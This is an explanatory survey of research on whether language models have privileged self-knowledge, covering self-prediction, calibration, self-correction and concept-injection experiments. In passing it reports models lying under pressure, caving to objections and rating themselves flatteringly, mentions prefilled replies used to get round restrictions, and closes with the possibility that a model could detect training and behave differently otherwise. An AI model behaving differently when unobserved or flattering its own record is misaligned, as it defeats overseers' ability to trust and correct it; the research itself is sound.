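Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it "exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". This tests for privileged access, which means knowing something about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would not know. A delivery robot that correctly predicts it will be late on Friday fails the test if a receptionist predicts the delay equally well.

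If an observer's report is as accurate as the subject's, that accuracy isn't evidence that the subject has privileged access, but doesn't prove that the subject lacks it. A driver and a passenger can both explain that the car stopped because the light was red, but the driver may also remember deciding to stop. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that Nisbett and Wilson's test was confounded because it relied on the similarity between participants and observers.

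### Two models predict one

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied this test to language models by asking each model about its behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate session, the researchers would show it the same phrase and ask for the second character of the response it would give. The correct answer would be "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

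Before any further training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), using about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model, the outside observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompts that were not in the training set.

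| Model to predict | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 percent | 31.8 percent (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 percent | 36.6 percent (Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

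In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be positive. Llama predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

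Binder and colleagues suggested that the models simulate themselves. As a model processes the question, it would first compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the second letter. This would explain why models fail to predict their long responses, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first word. McCarthy had expected a program's simulation of itself to be slow, and a language model that has to answer at once has very little time to run one.

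It is debatable how much self-knowledge this involves. Perhaps fine-tuning only teaches a model to ignore the words "if you were asked", answer the question silently and pick out a letter. The model would then have privileged access to its answer, since no other model would produce quite the same one, but it would not need to represent itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is therefore not enough for introspection in a strong sense. They compare what is missing to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp.

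Binder and colleagues compared a language model with an outside observer that had seen thousands of examples of the model's behaviour, whereas Nisbett and Bellows's observers had only a brief description of each detail. Almost two years after Binder's experiment, in August 2026, a review posted on an online forum claimed that no machine experiment in its collection had made such a comparison. That may be true of the posts it covered, which all came from one of the forum's topic labels, but it is false for the field as a whole. The review's other criticism, that these experiments don't follow a system over time, is better, because predicting its own answer to a prompt is much easier for a model than it is for a robot to predict at nine what it will believe at noon.

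### Choosing a fair observer

If Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o predicts them, the reason may be that the two models are very different. A model more similar to Llama would be harder to outperform. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training had started from.

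Song and colleagues studied grammar, where an experimenter can measure what a model has learned without asking it. A model assigns a probability to each of two sentences that differ in one word, and the difference shows which sentence it prefers. They then asked the model directly which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's.

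Model A's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of its twins or of other models from the same family. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

The comparison with twins is weaker evidence than it seems. If B's probabilities are almost the same as A's, A would predict B's almost as well as its own, even if it could read its own perfectly. The comparison with less similar relatives and the low correlations are more informative. Song and colleagues tested only open models and did not fine-tune them for self-prediction, so their result doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues. It does show that not every language model has the ability from the start.

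An observer can also be much simpler than a language model. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a small classifier that saw only the words of the sentences did at least as well. The labels must therefore have been partly visible in the text, and the model may have relied on the text rather than on its own activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

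The same problem arises with a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A model that has just written a wild sentence may correctly report that its temperature is high. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write factual or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs, a kind of video game creature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model that sees the same prompt and text can infer the temperature just as accurately.

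### A theory of AI assistants

People who ask a chatbot about itself usually want to know about its general behaviour, such as whether it gives in to pressure, rather than its next word. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge in 12 versions of language models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules, and abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked each model how often it would behave this way in different situations.

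From a description of the situation alone, the models' predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with their behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time, whatever the subject. Blandfort and Pawar then showed the models the exact test questions and compared several ways of predicting a model's behaviour:

| What they used as the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
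|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The model's answers about itself came last. They also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar concluded that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of how they differ from other assistants. The models did differ, since on some of the tests most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although some of them misbehaved so rarely that there was little to predict.

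Asking the models about "you" did make their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, their estimates were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, but it is compatible with Binder and colleagues' result. A model can find out how it would answer one prompt by computing the answer. But as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single computation contains the fact that the model gives in to 30 percent of objections. To know that, it would need something like McCarthy's journal. Yet even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of their own past behaviour, a different model that read the same records predicted their behaviour better than they did.

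In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result without fine-tuning. The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own next response and recognizing which of five similar questions had led to a given response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But Naphade and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

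Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without writing out any reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. This may be self-knowledge, or asking for a prediction may have led the model to a better answer without drawing on any knowledge about itself. In a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suspected led to a more careful analysis.

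Training can make models better at such predictions without giving them privileged access. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Before training, even strong models made odd mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent chance that its solution to a programming problem would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions used any. Training improved the overall scores of three open models. But when Llama and Qwen models were asked to predict each other, Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. In another pair, a model did predict itself better than the other model predicted it, so the evidence is mixed here as well.

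### Habits learned in training

A model may also be able to describe a habit it learned in training without being shown examples of it at the time. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of particular habits without ever describing the habits. A model trained on computer code with security flaws could state, "The code I write is insecure." Models trained to prefer gambles described themselves as fond of risk.

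These models seem to have drawn a correct conclusion about themselves from their own training. But Song and colleagues suggested that the original training text may already have connected insecure code with people who talk about writing it. Fine-tuning on the code would then make such talk more likely, whether or not the model had examined its own habits.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by testing habits that nobody would have written about. They fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings when choosing a flat. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately. As Singh and colleagues note, random weights are hard to guess from the question, so the accurate reports are good evidence that the models had learned something specific to themselves. They don't show that the models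 observe their decisions as they make them, because training may have stored a fact about the weights along with the habit.

Such stored facts can go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

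### Knowing what one knows

Schubert's robot could run ASK to get a yes or no answer about whether it knew something. A language model can give a probability instead. The model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives a 70 percent probability should be correct.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. This worked well on familiar kinds of questions, but the estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds. They also tested whether a model predicted its own knowledge better than a second model predicted it. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

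Further training can make a model less well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Developers can also train a model to decline more often when it lacks the answer. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on a set of short factual questions. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was much better at detecting when it lacked the answer. It declined 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong.

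In Blandfort and Pawar's 2026 experiment, models predicted how often they would answer exam questions correctly in various subjects. Their predictions were nearly useless when they saw only a subject's name or description, with a correlation of 0.06 with their actual accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.43 when they saw the questions, but their predictions of how AI agents in general would perform did about as well (0.40). The other models' average accuracy predicted a model's accuracy far better, with a correlation of 0.83. Models mostly do badly in the same subjects, so a model can judge difficulty fairly well without any information about itself.

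Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for privileged access by focusing on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They trained probes on a model's activations from before it answered to predict whether its answer would be correct. They then tried to make the same prediction from the activations of a different model processing the same question.

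Across all questions, the other model's activations were usually just as useful. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions where the models disagreed, but no advantage on maths problems. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a maths problem is reflected in the activations of any model that reads it.

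The advantage is small, and Ashuach and colleagues found it in fairly small models. A model might also fail to use this information, as the maze-playing model did when it walked into walls, and still answer confidently.

### Finding one's own errors

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether language models could judge their own answers well enough to improve them. They asked the models to review their answers and correct any mistakes, without saying whether there were any. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's score on a set of common-sense questions fell further, from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one review.

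The models changed too many correct answers into wrong ones. Some earlier experiments that reported successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. The models could often produce a better answer on a second try, but they failed at the first step of the metacognitive loop, noting that something had gone wrong.

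Training can improve a model's ability to correct its own errors. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to reward a model for getting maths problems right on a second attempt. Before the training, the second attempt lowered the model's score by 11.2 percentage points, but afterwards it raised the score by 4.4 points.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, sometimes learn to check their work without being specifically rewarded for checking. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model of January 2025, it based the rewards on correct final answers and on format. The model began to write "Wait" and go back over earlier steps. During training, its score on a difficult American maths competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Better checking may account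 for only part of this rise, because the model was also learning to reason better.

Later in 2025, Liwei Kang and colleagues examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer. The models usually checked the answer, but the checks rarely changed it. Stopping many of these checks early saved about a quarter of the reasoning text and lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percent. Much of what looks like self-correction in these models may therefore be confirmation of a right answer or failure to notice a wrong one. This result does not cover mistakes that the models caught before their first complete answer.

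In 2025 Ken Tsui tested whether language models correct their own errors as well as they correct a user's. He put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, most of them without special training in reasoning, the models were on average 64.5 percent less successful at correcting an error when it was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could recognize the error but did not check for it unprompted. Tsui thought this happened because training text seldom shows writers correcting themselves, while models that learn from the outcome of their reasoning get practice at it.

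More recent models can notice some kinds of interference with their work. The 2026 forum review describes an experiment that altered what four leading models had written earlier in a conversation. The models could tell altered from unaltered text well above chance, and they often mentioned the alteration without being asked. Some blamed themselves for it. However, a strange word is easier to detect than a faulty argument because it looks out of place to any careful reader.

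Language models can still fail to foresee a simple mistake of their own. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school maths problem whose answer was 623, which both models solved. They then added a short misleading statement to the problem. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts, and Gemini in all ten. When they showed the models both versions and asked whether the change would affect their answer, both models predicted that it would not.

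## Language models reporting a planted change in their internal state

Researchers can check a model's answer to a maths problem, but they usually have nothing to compare with its description of its own internal state. One solution is to change the state deliberately and ask the model whether it notices anything. The text stays the same, so an outside observer reading the conversation can only guess whether there was a change.

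Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models and called the method concept injection.

### Planting a concept

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers alter in turn. Researchers can change the activations between two layers by adding their own numbers to them.

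To find the right numbers for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply. Lindsey then did the same with other words and subtracted their average:

pattern for bread = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for other words

The subtraction removes what the requests have in common and leaves roughly what is special about bread. In a later conversation, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations at the same layer:

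new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

Suppose the lists had only three numbers. If the activations for bread were (4, 7, 1) and the average was (4, 5, 2), the pattern would be (0, 2, −1). At strength 2, the researcher would add (0, 4, −2) at every token.

The model first read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on only some trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Any injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

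A second language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model starts talking about the concept, such as bread, and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

### Four criteria

Lindsey set four conditions for saying that a model's description of its state shows introspective awareness:

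- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the model, not through words the model has already written.
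- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it. If an injection merely pushes a model to finish "I am thinking about" with "love", the model may not have registered anything until the word was out.

These criteria are stricter than McCarthy's definition of introspection, which covered any belief a machine forms about its own mental state. Concept injection tests the first three fairly directly but gives only indirect evidence for the fourth. A model injected with the concept "bread" can't answer "Do you detect an injected thought?" just by saying "bread", so it seems to need an extra step between the concept and the answer. But Lindsey did not find the representation that the fourth criterion requires.

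### What Claude noticed

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one. Opus 4 and 4.1 came out in 2025, so newer Claude models may perform differently.

With a weak injection, the model usually failed to detect the concept. With a very strong one, its output was dominated by the concept or became gibberish. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected thought even though the injection had affected its response. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

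In its successful replies, Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt artificial or intrusive. Lindsey warned that the model may have made up such details, since the experiment could verify only that a concept was injected and which one it was.

The model also did much better when the prompt specified what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. A model with this ability would therefore monitor its own state unreliably unless someone asked the right question.

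### Putting words in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, without telling it about injections. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting the bread pattern after the reply, did not have this effect.

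So the model decided at least partly by consulting what it had been representing before the reply, not just by rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" was a sensible answer. A person might similarly remember what they were about to say. This ability is useful outside the laboratory because people sometimes write the start of a model's reply themselves to get round its restrictions, and a model that can detect this is harder to manipulate.

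The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network. The layer that worked best in the first experiment, about two thirds of the way through, was not effective in this one. Lindsey concluded that the models probably have several narrow mechanisms for introspection instead of one general ability to inspect their own thoughts.

### A default answer of "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism behind the first experiment's results. Lindsey was on the team. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose weights anyone can download, and injected 500 concepts.

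The proposed circuit has two stages. Just after the point of injection, a very large number of features (patterns of activity that respond to something in particular) act as "evidence carriers". Each responds to certain kinds of disturbance and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. Later in the network, a smaller group of "gates" promotes the answer "no". The gates are most active when nothing unusual has happened. If enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

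To test this, the researchers injected concepts but held the gates at the activity they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. In the opposite test, they injected nothing but set the gates as if there had been an injection, and the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it. (The features come from a separately trained approximation of the model, which may not match the original exactly.)

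The ability to tell injected trials from normal ones appeared late in training. After the initial training on text, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. OLMo first told the two kinds of trial apart after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on the better answers alone did not work, so the contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter.

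Later training may also suppress the ability. Chatbots learn to refuse certain requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection of planted concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming them rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. False alarms rose much less, from 0 to 7.3 percent.

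A little extra training helped even more. The researchers trained a single pattern, added to the model's activations at all times, so that the model would report correctly on 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, the pattern raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms. The same layers remained important, so Macar and colleagues think the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models for the same task, and their best model detected 95.5 percent of injections. But a high score after training is weak evidence of what a model could do before it.

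### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

A model may carry information about an injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found this in a 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (*Latent Introspection*, 2026).

Researchers injected a concept only during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it had detected anything. Because the injection had ended and the researchers had fixed the model's earlier reply in advance, the model could not rely on a continuing disturbance or on strange words in that reply. The only clue was in the activations the model had stored while reading the first exchange.

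The model's answers showed almost no sign that it had detected the injection, which raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 percent. The researchers then used the logit lens, which shows what word a model would choose if it had to answer from the activations at an earlier layer. A difference between injected and normal trials appeared around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

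Pearson-Vogel and colleagues brought much of this signal into the answer by changing the prompt. They added a summary of Lindsey's results and a document explaining how a language model could have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while the false-alarm rate was 0.8 percent.

Other results don't fit well with the explanation that the model needed to learn that introspection was possible. When the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was highest with meaningless filler text instead of the document, at 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. The wording clearly affects accuracy, but nobody has a good explanation of why.

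The experiment still shows that a model's negative answer is weak evidence that it lacks information about its state. The default "no" that Macar and colleagues found could explain the loss of the signal, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether the same features were responsible.

### Would it have said yes to anything?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" simply by disturbing it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

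Injections raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by almost the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or was an absurd one, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" This was true at every layer and strength. The strongest injection raised the score by 3.19 points for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 points for the absurd questions. The model's 97.3 percent accuracy at detecting injections, after the researchers corrected for its usual preference for "no", may therefore reflect a general shift toward "yes".

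Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The bias may therefore mainly affect small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain report the same problem in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) and acknowledge this possibility.

However, unrelated questions may be too easy a check. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used questions more like the one about injected thoughts. Their main model was Qwen3-235B, one of the largest models that anyone can download. At one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 percent of the time after an injection, and agreed 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When the researchers injected at certain other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

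At the best layers, though, the model answered "yes" more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of these. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the model was detecting something, although bias explained part of its apparent success.

Macar and colleagues gave a different argument against the idea that an injected pattern simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". They subtracted the pattern for one concept from the pattern for another and injected the difference, then injected its opposite. If a pattern worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", its opposite should push it towards "no". But for 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference and its opposite.

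### Three quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple"

Naming the injected concept is less impressive than noticing the injection. Injecting the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to output "bread" whether or not it detects the cause, so once the model has reported detecting a thought, the injection itself can make it name the right concept.

Lederman and Mahowald examined cases in which Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess of Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3 percent. If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen became much worse at naming the concept when the researchers stopped the injection before the model's reply began.

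Researchers concluded that some language models with a planted change in their internal state detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice a preference and make up a plausible reason for it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. After the injection had ended, their model had to pick the concept by number from a list of nine, shuffled each time. A push towards the word "death" doesn't help a model choose the number beside it. Near the end of the network, and with the most favourable prompt, the model picked "programming" almost every time and "death" 89 percent of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". So information about some concepts had survived. But with the prompts that worked best for identifying the concept, the model could not tell whether there had been an injection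 at all. It may have been using the leftover concept without recognizing that it had been injected.

### Which sentence did they change?

A better test is to ask the model which sentence the injection was in. A general push towards "yes" does not favour sentence 4 over sentence 7, and knowing the name of the concept does not help the model locate the injection either.

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. The model, which had failed the yes-or-no test, picked the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 percent accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the concept at later layers.

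Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the option "none", so their test covered both whether there was an injection and where. They injected a concept at one of ten words or made no change, and they scored only the first token of the answer. These are the averages over six ways of labelling the words:

| Model | Found the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
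|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 percent | 89.4 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 percent | 62.8 percent |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 percent | 87.8 percent |

These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. The scores also depended on how the words were labeled, and with shuffled digits as labels, Llama answered "none" correctly in only 13.3 percent of trials.

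Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. One group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which word it chose. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the models most often named that word. This mechanism resembles the gates that Macar and colleagues found, though no single attention head seemed to matter much in Macar's experiment. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model needs to carry information about position only if it is asked about position.

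In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used random disturbances instead of concepts. They showed a model two sentences and disturbed its activations at one of them, either by adding random noise or by setting randomly chosen activations to zero, which is called dropout. They tested eight models, including the recent Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80 percent of the time, and most did so every time.

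The researchers also asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals, to test whether the disturbance drew the models' attention so that they would pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Over a range of disturbance strengths, the models still answered more than 95 percent of these questions correctly and could also find the disturbed sentence.

### How hard is it to find the sentence?

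OLMo could locate a disturbance before its developers trained it to be a chatbot, but it could not yet reliably answer yes-or-no questions about injected thoughts. The model seems to have the information first and to learn from later training when to say "yes" or "no".

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what OLMo 3 32B reported with what a simple probe could read from its activations. They changed one of nine sentences, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

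| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2 percent | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 percent | 11.1 percent |
| End of the initial training | 99.1 percent | 89.6 percent |

The probe beat chance even in a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything about itself. The network's architecture spreads the trace of an injection to later tokens, and the trace is easy to read. A model that finds the right sentence may have learned to use this trace without being able to inspect anything else about its processing. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the same information as the probe.

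The result also depended heavily on which layer received the injection. At the end of the initial training, the model's own answers were right 89.6 percent of the time after an injection at layer 0, but only 37.7 percent after one at layer 6. An experimenter who tried only one layer could easily underestimate the model.

### Something unusual, or something inside?

A model that correctly reports an injection might be reacting to anything odd about its situation. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with bread." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected real injections fairly well, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the researchers added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text, the models could not reliably distinguish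 altered text from altered activations.

Another model in the same study, Qwen2.5 72B, almost never reported an injection. The prompt may have been partly responsible. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a version of this model, they got accuracies of 79 to 94 percent with a document of any kind added to the prompt, and only 55 percent without one.

A general alarm for unusual activity would not meet Singh and colleagues' strong standard for introspection, because it doesn't need to represent the model's states as such. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report depends on the change in the right way. A report that comes from the model's state meets the weaker definition, even if the model can say only that something is unusual. But the distinction matters to anyone relying on the report. A delivery robot that reports a camera fault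 whenever it sees a strange parcel is responding to its internal state, but an engineer will waste time checking a camera that works.

Some models can also identify the type of disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a disturbance was noise or dropout. Without examples, Qwen3 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered more accurately as the disturbance became stronger. Most other models needed labelled examples. Developers use dropout mainly during training, so Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model might one day recognize from its activations alone that it is being trained, and behave differently when it is not.
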